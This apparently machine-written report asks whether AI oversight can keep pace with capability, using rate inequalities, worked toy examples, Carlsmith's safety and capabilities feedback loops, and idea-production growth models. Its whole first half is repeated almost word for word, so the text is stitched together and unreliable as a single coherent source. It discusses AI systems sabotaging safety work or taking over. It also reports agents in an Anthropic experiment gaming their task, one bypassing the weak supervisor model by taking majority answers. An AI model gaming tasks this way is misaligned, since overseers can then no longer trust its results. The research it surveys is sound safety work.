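# Does oversight grow as fast as AI capability? Formal models and measurements

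## The claim that oversight must outgrow capability

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it does and correcting it when it goes wrong. The overseer can be a person, a team, or another AI model. During training, the overseer compares or scores the system's answers, and the training process shifts the system towards the kind of answer that was rated well. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a text predictor into an assistant, the model learns from people's preferences between answers. After deployment, the overseer reads the system's logs, approves or blocks its actions, and investigates its failures.

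Oversight requires an overseer who can tell good work from bad, and that becomes harder as the overseen system improves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, at which point their developers could hardly tell whether the models were doing what they should. Agents may also act, and interact with other agents, faster than anyone can follow, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that kill switches and rollbacks may not work against them. Human approval can also become a formality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that for approval to mean anything, a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Company policy can grant that authority, but it can't make a ten-thousand-line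 code change readable in an afternoon.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as how to use limited amounts of human oversight effectively. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which made the overseer's limited ability a concern as well as limited attention. Proposed remedies include giving the overseer more computing power and having two strong systems debate each other before a weaker judge, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits*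 reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

The difficulty of oversight depends on the capability gap, which is the difference in general ability between the overseen system and the overseer on a stated scale. A method that works at a small gap may fail at a large one. If the gap widens with each generation of models, oversight that works today will eventually stop working unless it improves. This concern motivates the claim that oversight must grow at least as fast as capability. This report calls that type of claim a rate condition.

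### The basic inequality

Sienicki and Sienicki give the simplest mathematical version. They write $C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$, and $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The difference is

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

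and it widens whenever

$$\frac{dC_{\text{AI}}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\text{control}}}{dt}.$$

The rate condition requires that this inequality never hold for long. $G$ compares what AI can do with everything that constrains it. The overseer's ability is only one of those constraints, so $G$ is broader than the capability gap between an overseer and the system it oversees.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the subtraction makes sense only on fixed, commensurate scales, and they do not calibrate any. Doing so would require expressing capability as the demands it places on particular safeguards, then rating the safeguards against those demands. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. Even with commensurate scales, they prefer a separate requirement for each kind of failure, because a good aggregate score can hide an unprotected channel.

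A widening gap also does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since the existing safeguards may have some margin. Even if the gap narrows, the arrangement may be unsafe, because a bad arrangement can improve for years and remain bad. The two authors do accept a conditional result. If the gap starts below some justified critical value, that value stays fixed, and the gap never widens, then the gap remains below the critical value. The rate condition therefore supports the argument, but only alongside a claim about the starting level.

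They also compare the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems with the typical time needed to assess a change and respond to it. Suppose a developer ships a change every two months and needs three months to evaluate each one, one at a time. The backlog then grows by a month of work with every release, unless the developer delays releases or the old restrictions happen to cover the new behaviour.

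### Four versions of the claim

"Oversight must keep up" can mean several things, and in practice one can hold without the others. Let $S$ stand for oversight and $C$ for capability, both positive numbers on some agreed scale.

The inequality above requires that the difference $S - C$ not shrink, so it compares how many units each side gains. One could instead require that the ratio $S/C$ not fall, which compares percentage growth. One condition can hold while the other fails in the same year. If oversight goes from 200 to 215 while capability goes from 100 to 110, the difference grows from 100 to 105, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.95. A ratio suits quantities that multiply, such as the number of AI agents at work, while a difference suits rating scales like the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' scores gives the chance that one beats the other.

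A further version leaves the calendar out and looks at how much oversight each additional unit of capability brings with it, or $dS/dC$. Experiments often take a related approach: *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues that treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap, whatever the date at which that gap arises. The attraction is that better AI can itself help overseers. Suppose people's own research adds $h$ units of oversight a year regardless of what AI can do, and AI assistance adds $k$ units for every unit of capability. Then

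$$\frac{dS}{dt} = h + k\,\frac{dC}{dt},$$

and for $k < 1$ the lead holds only while $dC/dt \le h/(1-k)$. With $h = 10$ and $k = 0.6$, capability may rise by 25 units a year and no faster. If $k$ reaches 1, the speed limit disappears, and slowing AI down is no longer necessary to preserve the lead. Much of the disagreement about whether to slow AI development is, in effect, a disagreement about $k$. (Proper growth equations let $h$ and $k$ change over time, which this toy version does not.)

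Finally, limited time and money restrict how much AI work overseers can cover. If AI systems produce $W$ units of work, adequate oversight takes an amount $c$ of time or money per unit, and the overseers have a budget $B$, then full coverage requires $cW \le B$. If the work quadruples while a fully used budget grows by half, $c$ must fall to three-eighths of its earlier value. For software engineering, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes reducing $c$ by having people check the decisions and contracts that govern a codebase, which are short and few, while machines compare each change with those decisions. The paper states the opinion that the boundary of human authority should stay where it is as capability grows, while the cost of exercising that authority falls. Even where oversight is technically feasible, *Regulating AI Agents* observes that expensive supervision can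 cancel the benefit of having an autonomous agent.

### Starting level, rate and deadline

Growth rates alone do little to determine whether oversight is adequate, as a made-up example shows. In the example, oversight and capability are measured on the same scale, and oversight is adequate whenever it is at least as high as capability. Capability starts at 100 and doubles every year. The example compares two histories of oversight, one that starts high and grows slowly and one that starts low and grows fast.

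| Year | Capability, doubling yearly | Oversight from 200, growing 50% a year | Oversight from 10, tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 30 |
| 2 | 400 | 450 | 90 |
| 3 | 800 | 675 | 270 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,013 | 810 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,519 | 2,430 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,278 | 7,290 |

If oversight starts at $S_0$ and multiplies by $a$ each year, while capability starts at $C_0$ and multiplies by $b$, the curves cross at

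$$t^* = \frac{\ln(S_0/C_0)}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

For the slow-growing oversight this gives $\ln 2/\ln(4/3)$, or about 2.4 years, after which capability stays ahead. Oversight's lead is 100 units at both the start and the end of the first year, but its ratio to capability falls from 2 to 1.5, so someone who tracked only the difference between those two dates would have had no warning.

The fast-growing oversight satisfies the ratio version of the rate condition from the first day but is inadequate for about 5.7 years. The shortfall in units grows for the first four and a half years, to about 860, and then shrinks. Capability has multiplied roughly fifty-fold by the time oversight catches up.

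If systems become able to cause a catastrophe at 1,000 units of capability, which they reach after about 3.3 years, oversight has to be good enough by then. The slow-growing oversight will have reached about 770 and the fast-growing about 385. Neither is enough, and the one with the better growth rate is further behind. If developers instead stopped for good at 300 units, which they reach after about 19 months, the slow-growing oversight would be at about 380 and its poor growth rate would never matter. A condition on growth rates is therefore informative only when it comes with a starting level and a deadline for adequate oversight, given as a date or a level of capability.

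In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether AI can automate alignment research "as fast as" capabilities research. The team concedes in a footnote that this is not the right term, since no objective mapping connects progress in the two. It considers the important question to be whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level.

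### Two feedback loops

The hope that overseers might improve along with the systems they oversee took its present form in 2018, when Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed amplification. In this scheme, a person works with copies of a model to answer questions too hard for either alone, and the model then trains on the answers. The same year, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as using AI to help humans evaluate AI. Both schemes use current systems to help oversee later ones. In the notation above, they are meant to raise $k$, but neither guarantees that $k$ will be high enough.

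The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned this hope into an argument about the relative speeds of safety and capability progress. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) starts with the condition that each developer must keep its capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far) within its safety range (the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely). Carlsmith compares this to exploring a cave coated in toxic slime. Safety progress is the heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is the torch that reveals it, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear.

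Carlsmith's sequel, *AI for AI safety* (2025), adds speed to the argument by comparing two feedback loops. In the capabilities feedback loop, more capable AI systems do more of the research that produces still more capable systems. In the safety feedback loop, AI systems that people can already use safely help improve safety methods, risk evaluation and restraint, which gives people safe access to stronger systems that can help more. Carlsmith argues that if fast and plentiful AI labour drives capabilities research while scarce human labour still limits safety research, the frontier will soon leave the safety range. He limits this claim to cases where the alignment problem is fairly hard and nobody exercises much restraint. In those cases, the safety loop has to either extend the range quickly enough to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain that loop. He thinks it may be best to use a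 limited supply of restraint in a "sweet spot" where systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to disempower humanity, though he is unsure whether such a zone exists or would last long enough to be useful.

One commenter on the essay objected that the capability frontier and the safety range are far from independent, since most interventions move both, and that different developers have different levels of each. The commenter suggested working with the average and the difference of the two instead, and also doubted that the safety range is well defined, because what a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from what it will deploy safely. Carlsmith accepted that the two levels are not independent but found it natural to think of risk as rising with the frontier, and of safety as having to keep up. If the same research moves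 both levels, anyone measuring their separate growth rates must first decide how to divide the credit for it.

A more damaging objection is that no safety loop exists in the way a capabilities loop does. Capabilities researchers get easy, reliable feedback because they can see whether a new training method raises a benchmark score or a product earns money, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment research on very powerful systems has no equivalent, because the direct test is to deploy the system and see whether catastrophe follows. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. An AI trader can practise with a virtual wallet before moving to a real one, with risk rising gradually. For the alignment of a superintelligence, the only safe substitute may be whether the research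 looks good to human evaluators, which is a poor target to optimize.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that extra AI labour could even make matters worse. AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without intending sabotage, because many alignment tasks lack clear criteria and human judgement of them is systematically wrong. Measured oversight would then rise without any rise in actual oversight. Carlsmith anticipates part of this problem. His own list of objections starts with failures of evaluation, followed by AI systems that selectively sabotage safety work, and then the possibility that any system capable enough to help is also capable enough to take over.

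The follow-up essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) replies that evaluation problems also hold back capabilities research and most other work that companies would like to automate, so commercial pressure will push companies to solve them. It adds that much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people check fairly well, and that automating this part would help with the rest, for instance by testing oversight methods. The argument about commercial pressure seems to me the weaker of the two.

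## The claim that oversight must outgrow capability

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it does and correcting its mistakes. The overseer can be a person, a team, or another AI model. During training, the overseer compares or scores the system's answers, and the training process shifts the system towards the kind of answer that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of turning a text predictor into an assistant, the model learns from people's preferences between answers. After deployment, the overseer reads the system's logs, approves or blocks its actions, and investigates its failures.

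All of this assumes an overseer who can tell good work from bad, which becomes harder as the overseen system improves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, so that their developers would struggle to tell whether the models were doing what they should. Agents may also act, and interact with other agents, faster than anyone can follow, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that kill switches and rollbacks might not work against them. Human approval can also become a formality. According to Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is meaningful only if the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Company policy can grant the authority, but reviewers would still be unable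 to read and understand a ten-thousand-line change in an afternoon.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system reliably. Its meaning has shifted somewhat since 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to use limited amounts of human oversight effectively. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which adds the overseer's limited ability to the original concern about limited attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which cites both definitions, reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Proposed methods include giving the overseer more computing power and having strong systems debate each other,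 but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

The difficulty of overseeing an AI system depends on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the system and its overseer on a stated scale. An oversight method that works when the gap is small may fail when it is large. If the gap widens with each generation of models, oversight that works today will eventually stop working unless it improves. This worry motivates the rate condition, the claim that safety holds only if some measure of oversight grows at least as fast as some measure of capability.

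### The basic inequality

Sienicki and Sienicki give the simplest mathematical version. They write $C_{\text{AI}}(t)$ for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$, and $C_{\text{control}}(t)$ for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The difference is

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

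and it widens whenever

$$\frac{dC_{\text{AI}}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\text{control}}}{dt}.$$

The rate condition requires the reverse, that control grow at least as fast as capability. $G$ is broader than the capability gap between an overseer and the system it oversees, because it compares what AI can do with everything that constrains it, including the overseer's ability.

The two authors are careful to say that little follows from this. The subtraction makes sense only on fixed, commensurate scales, and they calibrate none. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them commensurate. One would have to measure capability by the demands it places on particular safeguards, then rate the safeguards against those demands. Even then, the authors would usually keep separate requirements for separate kinds of failure, because a good aggregate score can hide an unprotected channel.

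A widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since the existing safeguards may have margin to spare. A bad arrangement can also improve for years and remain bad, so a narrowing gap does not prove safety. Sienicki and Sienicki do allow a conditional result. If the gap starts below a justified critical value, that value stays fixed, and the gap never widens, then the gap remains below the critical value. The rate condition therefore supports a conclusion about safety only alongside a claim about the starting level.

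They also compare the typical time between consequential changes to deployed systems with the typical time needed to assess and respond to a change. Suppose a developer ships a change every two months and needs three months to evaluate each one, working through them in order. The delay then grows by a month with every release, unless the developer postpones releases or the old restrictions happen to cover the new behaviour.

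### Four versions of the claim

"Oversight must keep up" can mean several things, and in practice one can be true while another is false. Let $S$ stand for oversight and $C$ for capability, both positive numbers on some agreed scale.

The inequality above requires that the difference $S - C$ not shrink, so it depends on how many units each side gains. One could instead require that the ratio $S/C$ not fall, which depends on percentage growth. One requirement can be met in a year when the other is not. If oversight goes from 200 to 215 while capability goes from 100 to 110, the difference grows from 100 to 105, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.95. A ratio suits quantities that multiply, such as the number of AI agents at work, while a difference suits rating scales like the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' scores gives the chance that one beats the other.

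A further version leaves the calendar out and looks at how much oversight each additional unit of capability brings with it, or $dS/dC$. Some experiments take a related approach: *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues that treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap, whatever the date at which that gap arises. The attraction is that better AI can itself help overseers. Suppose people's own research adds $h$ units of oversight a year regardless of what AI can do, and AI assistance adds $k$ units for every unit of capability. Then

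$$\frac{dS}{dt} = h + k\,\frac{dC}{dt},$$

and for $k < 1$ the lead holds only while $dC/dt \le h/(1-k)$. With $h = 10$ and $k = 0.6$, capability may rise by 25 units a year and no faster. If $k$ reaches 1, the speed limit disappears, and preserving the lead no longer requires anyone to slow AI down. People who disagree about whether AI development must slow may therefore be disagreeing about $k$. (Proper growth equations let $h$ and $k$ change over time, which this toy version does not.)

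Finally, oversight takes time and money. If AI systems produce $W$ units of work, adequate oversight costs $c$ per unit, and the overseers have a budget $B$ in hours or money, then full coverage requires $cW \le B$. If the budget just covers the work at first, and the work then quadruples while the budget grows by half, $c$ must fall to three-eighths of its original value. For software, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes lowering the cost by having people check the decisions and contracts that govern a codebase, which are short and few, while machines handle the step from those decisions to each change. It states as an opinion that the boundary of human authority should stay where it is as capability grows, while the cost of exercising that authority falls. Even where oversight is technically feasible, expensive supervision can cancel the benefit of having an autonomous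 agent, as *Regulating AI Agents* observes.

### Starting level, rate and deadline

Growth rates alone show little about whether oversight is adequate, as a made-up example illustrates. In the example, oversight and capability share a scale, and oversight is adequate whenever its number is at least as high as capability's. Capability starts at 100 and doubles every year. The example compares two histories of oversight, one that starts high and grows slowly and one that starts low and grows fast.

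| Year | Capability, doubling yearly | Oversight from 200, growing 50% a year | Oversight from 10, tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 30 |
| 2 | 400 | 450 | 90 |
| 3 | 800 | 675 | 270 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,013 | 810 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,519 | 2,430 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,278 | 7,290 |

If oversight starts at $S_0$ and multiplies by $a$ each year, while capability starts at $C_0$ and multiplies by $b$, the curves cross at

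$$t^* = \frac{\ln(S_0/C_0)}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

For the slow-growing oversight this gives $\ln 2/\ln(4/3)$, or about 2.4 years, after which capability stays ahead. Oversight leads by 100 units at both the start and the end of the first year, although the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, so someone who measured only the difference each year would have had no warning by then.

The fast-growing oversight satisfies the ratio version of the rate condition from the first day but remains inadequate for about 5.7 years. The shortfall grows for the first four and a half years, to about 860 units, and then shrinks. By the time oversight catches up, capability has grown roughly fifty-fold.

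Suppose also that systems become able to cause a catastrophe at 1,000 units of capability, which they reach after about 3.3 years. By then, the slow-growing oversight is at about 770 and the fast-growing oversight at about 385. Neither is sufficient, and the one with the better growth rate is further behind. If developers instead stopped for good at 300 units, which they reach after about 19 months, the slow-growing oversight would be at about 380, above the level of capability, and its poor growth rate would never matter. A rate condition is informative only if it includes a starting level and a date, or a level of capability, by which oversight has to be good enough.

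Some people who use the language of speed acknowledge its limits. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether AI can automate alignment research "as fast as" capabilities research, but concedes in a footnote that this is not the right term because no objective mapping connects progress in the two fields. The important question is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level.

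### Two feedback loops

Two influential proposals from 2018 aimed to help overseers improve along with the systems they oversee. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person works with copies of a model to answer questions too hard for either alone, and the model then trains on the answers. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as using AI to help humans evaluate AI. Both schemes use current systems to help oversee later ones. In the notation above, they are meant to raise $k$, but neither guarantees that $k$ will be high enough.

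By 2025 the hope had become an argument about the relative speeds of safety and capability progress. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), starts from a condition on levels, which is that each developer must keep its capability frontier within its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far, and the range is the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a cave coated in toxic slime. Safety progress is the heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is the torch that reveals it, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear.

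Carlsmith's sequel, *AI for AI safety* (2025), adds speed to the argument by comparing two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI systems do more of the research that produces still more capable systems. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely help improve safety methods, risk evaluation and restraint, which gives people safe access to stronger systems that can help more. Carlsmith argues that if fast and plentiful AI labour drives capabilities research while safety research still depends on scarce human labour, the frontier will soon leave the safety range. He limits this claim to cases where the alignment problem is fairly hard and nobody exercises much restraint. In those cases, the safety loop has to either extend the range fast enough to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain that loop. He suggests that limited restraint may be best used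 in a "sweet spot" where systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to disempower humanity, though he is unsure whether such a zone exists or would last long enough to be useful.

One commenter on the essay objected to treating the capability frontier and the safety range as separate levels. The commenter argued that the two are far from independent and differ between developers, and suggested using their average and difference instead. The commenter also found the safety range hard to define, since what a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from what it would manage in practice. Carlsmith accepted that the two levels are not independent but found it natural to think of risk as rising with the frontier, and of safety as having to keep up. If the same research raises both levels, anyone measuring their growth rates must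 first decide how to divide its effect between them.

A more damaging objection is that there is no safety loop comparable to the capabilities loop. Feedback on capabilities research is easy to get and hard to dispute. A company can see whether a new training method raises a benchmark score or a product earns money, and it can try again after a failure. Alignment research on very powerful systems has no equivalent, because the direct test is to deploy the system and see whether catastrophe follows. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. An AI trader can practise with a virtual wallet before moving to a real one, with risk rising gradually. For the alignment of a superintelligence, the only safe feedback may be whether the research looks good to human evaluators, which is a poor thing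 to optimize.

On this view, extra AI labour could make matters worse. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without intending sabotage, because many of the tasks lack clear criteria and human judgement of them is systematically wrong. Measured oversight would then rise while actual oversight did not. Carlsmith partly anticipates this problem, putting failures of evaluation first in his own list of objections. Next on the list are AI systems that selectively sabotage safety work, and the possibility that any system capable enough to help is also capable enough to take over.

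He replies in the follow-up essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that companies will work on solving evaluation problems for commercial reasons, because these problems also hold back capabilities research and much other work that companies want to automate. He adds that a good deal of alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people check fairly well, and that automating this part would help with the rest, for instance by testing oversight methods.

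The appeal to commercial effort is the weaker half of this argument. A reader of the essay pointed out that business failures tend to become obvious, as when a company hires a poor head of marketing and eventually notices that it lacks customers. An owner who cannot evaluate any step of an AI system's work can still wait to see whether it makes money. In another exchange below the essay, Carlsmith granted that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

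The half about empirical research has since gained some support. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on a stand-in for scalable oversight. The task was to train a strong model on a much weaker model's labels and close as much as possible of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents closed 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But their best method brought no statistically significant improvement at production scale, where Anthropic had tried only one idea, with a simple scoring method. Some agents also gamed the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it bypassed the weak model altogether.

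In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader test, in which agents worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect benchmark score, depending on the failure, and the agents needed six hours on average to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also picked failures that public benchmarks already measure, and they count scalable oversight among the hard-to-supervise tasks they left out. Their result is good evidence for a safety loop where feedback is easy to get, but the objection concerns tasks where feedback is hard to get.

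A safety loop that runs slower than the capabilities loop might still be enough if oversight starts with a wide margin, or if developers hold the frontier back while safety research catches up. But Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that the safety loop also stalls while the frontier stands still, because safety researchers get no stronger systems to work with.

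## Growth models of safety research and capability research

Carlsmith compares the speeds of two feedback loops but gives no equation for either. The idea production function from growth economics can describe both. It relates the speed of technological progress to the amount of research labour and the current level of the technology.

### The idea production function

For AI software, a common form is

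$$\dot A = c\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the quality of the software, $\dot A$ is its rate of improvement, $E$ is the effective amount of research labour and $c$ is a constant. The powers $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are the returns exponents. Dividing both sides by $A$ makes their meaning easier to see, because the left side becomes the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

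The exponent $\lambda$ measures the returns to labour. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the labour to double the growth rate of its software quality. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1 and labour stays constant, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles.

Doubling research labour does not necessarily double progress. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output, but when two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is nearly worthless. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows for this by assuming that $\lambda$ is at most 1.

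Feedback enters when AI systems do the research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, with the workforce growing further as the systems improve. The simplest way to represent full automation is to make labour proportional to software quality, $E = kA$. Then

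$$\dot A = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda - \beta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $A$ grows exponentially. If it is negative, growth slows over time. If it is positive, the growth rate rises with $A$, and $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date, $T^* = 1/(\varepsilon c k^{\lambda} A_0^{\varepsilon})$. Economists call this a singularity or blow-up and generally take it as the point where the equation stops describing reality.

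In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the central estimates from the GovAI working paper, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which give $\varepsilon = 0.39$. If capability initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the blow-up is about 17 months away. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast, and that caution is sensible because 1.40 is well above the limit of 1 that other modellers impose. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ would be $-0.01$ and there would be no blow-up, although lowering $\lambda$ might also require re-estimating $\beta$.

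Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that even with a positive $\varepsilon$, growth can't become singular unless the time needed to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero. Li and colleagues prove that, in a version of their equation, any fixed delay before improvements reach the research workforce removes the singularity. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of $A$ eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a feedback loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. Their simulation reaches a singularity within six years after full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere.

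### A race at a fixed budget share

Li and colleagues then add an equation for oversight. Let $S$ measure oversight capability, including alignment, control and monitoring. A fixed share $\theta$ of AI labour works on oversight and the remaining $1-\theta$ on capability:

$$\dot A = c\,A^{1-\beta}\big((1-\theta)kA\big)^{\lambda}, \qquad \dot S = c_S\,S^{1-\beta_S}(\theta kA)^{\lambda_S}.$$

Oversight research has its own returns exponents, $\lambda_S$ and $\beta_S$. Both equations contain $A$ in the labour term, so better AI speeds up both kinds of research. But better oversight neither increases capability nor adds to the labour for oversight research, so the model lacks the feedback in Carlsmith's safety loop.

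The long-run outcome follows from dividing the second equation by the first, which removes time:

$$\frac{dS}{dA} = q\,S^{1-\beta_S}A^{\lambda_S-\varepsilon-1}, \qquad q = \frac{c_S(\theta k)^{\lambda_S}}{c\,((1-\theta)k)^{\lambda}}.$$

Moving the power of $S$ to the left and integrating from the starting values $A_0$ and $S_0$ gives, whenever $\lambda_S \neq \varepsilon$,

$$S^{\beta_S} = S_0^{\beta_S} + \frac{\beta_S\,q}{\lambda_S-\varepsilon}\left(A^{\lambda_S-\varepsilon} - A_0^{\lambda_S-\varepsilon}\right).$$

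Suppose $\lambda_S$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The power of $A$ in the bracket is then negative, so that term shrinks towards zero as $A$ grows and $S$ approaches a finite ceiling. If $\lambda_S$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, $S$ grows without limit, roughly as $A^{(\lambda_S-\varepsilon)/\beta_S}$. Dividing by $A$ and writing $\varepsilon_S = \lambda_S - \beta_S$ gives

$$\frac{S}{A} \;\propto\; A^{(\varepsilon_S-\varepsilon)/\beta_S}.$$

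The ratio of oversight to capability therefore falls to zero if $\varepsilon_S < \varepsilon$ and rises without limit if $\varepsilon_S > \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon_S = \varepsilon$, it settles at $q^{1/\beta_S}$. (At $\lambda_S = \varepsilon$, $S$ grows only logarithmically and the ratio still falls to zero.) This is Theorem 6.3 of the paper. The budget share $\theta$ appears only in $q$, so changing it moves the curve up or down but doesn't change whether the ratio falls to zero or rises without limit. When $\varepsilon_S = \varepsilon$, $\theta$ sets the final ratio.

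With capability exponents of 1.40 and 1.01, so that $\varepsilon = 0.39$, three made-up pairs of oversight exponents give three outcomes near the blow-up:

| $\lambda_S$ | $\beta_S$ | $\varepsilon_S$ | Growth of oversight $S$ | $S/A$ after a tenfold rise in $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | as $A^{0.76}$, without limit | 58% of its previous value |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | as $A^{1.22}$, without limit | 166% of its previous value |
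| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | up to a finite ceiling | tends to 10% of its previous value |

With exponents of 1.0 and 0.8, oversight keeps improving indefinitely but falls behind capability. After a thousandfold rise in capability, oversight is about 190 times better than before, but its ratio to capability has fallen to about a fifth of its initial value. Lowering $\beta_S$ to 0.5, which slows the rate at which oversight ideas get harder to find, reverses the result.

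$S$ has a ceiling in the last row because the blow-up leaves oversight researchers too little time. Their workforce becomes enormous, but only for an instant, and returns to labour are too low for the extra workers to make up for the lost time. If a fixed delay prevents the blow-up, research continues forever and $S$ has no ceiling, although it may still fall behind capability.

### Moving labour to oversight as capability grows

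A constant share of labour for oversight delays the blow-up but can't prevent it. Since $T^*$ is proportional to $(1-\theta)^{-\lambda}$, diverting half the workforce multiplies the remaining time by $2^{1.4}$, or about 2.6. Proposition 6.2 considers a share that rises with capability, leaving

$$1-\theta(A) = \left(\frac{A}{A_0}\right)^{-\gamma}$$

of the labour for capability research. The labour that remains there grows only as $A^{1-\gamma}$, so the exponent that governs the explosion falls from $\lambda-\beta$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma)-\beta$. It reaches zero when $\gamma = 1-\beta/\lambda$. Below that threshold capability still blows up, at the threshold it grows exponentially, and above it growth is only polynomial.

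For exponents of 1.40 and 1.01, the threshold is 0.279. Holding capability to exponential growth would mean diverting 47% of labour from capability research once capability is ten times today's level, and 85% once it is a thousand times. At that point, capability research would still have about 146 times as much labour as at the start, because the workforce would have grown a thousandfold.

Removing the explosion does not ensure that oversight keeps up. Example 6.4 shows this with $\lambda = 2$, $\beta = 1$, all constants equal to 1, and a retained share of $A^{-1/2}$, which is exactly the threshold. Capability then obeys $\dot A = A$ and grows as $e^t$. For oversight, the example takes $\lambda_S = 1$ and $\beta_S = 2$, so ideas get harder to find quickly:

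$$\dot S = \frac{\theta(A)\,A}{S}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}S^2 = 2\left(e^t - e^{t/2}\right).$$

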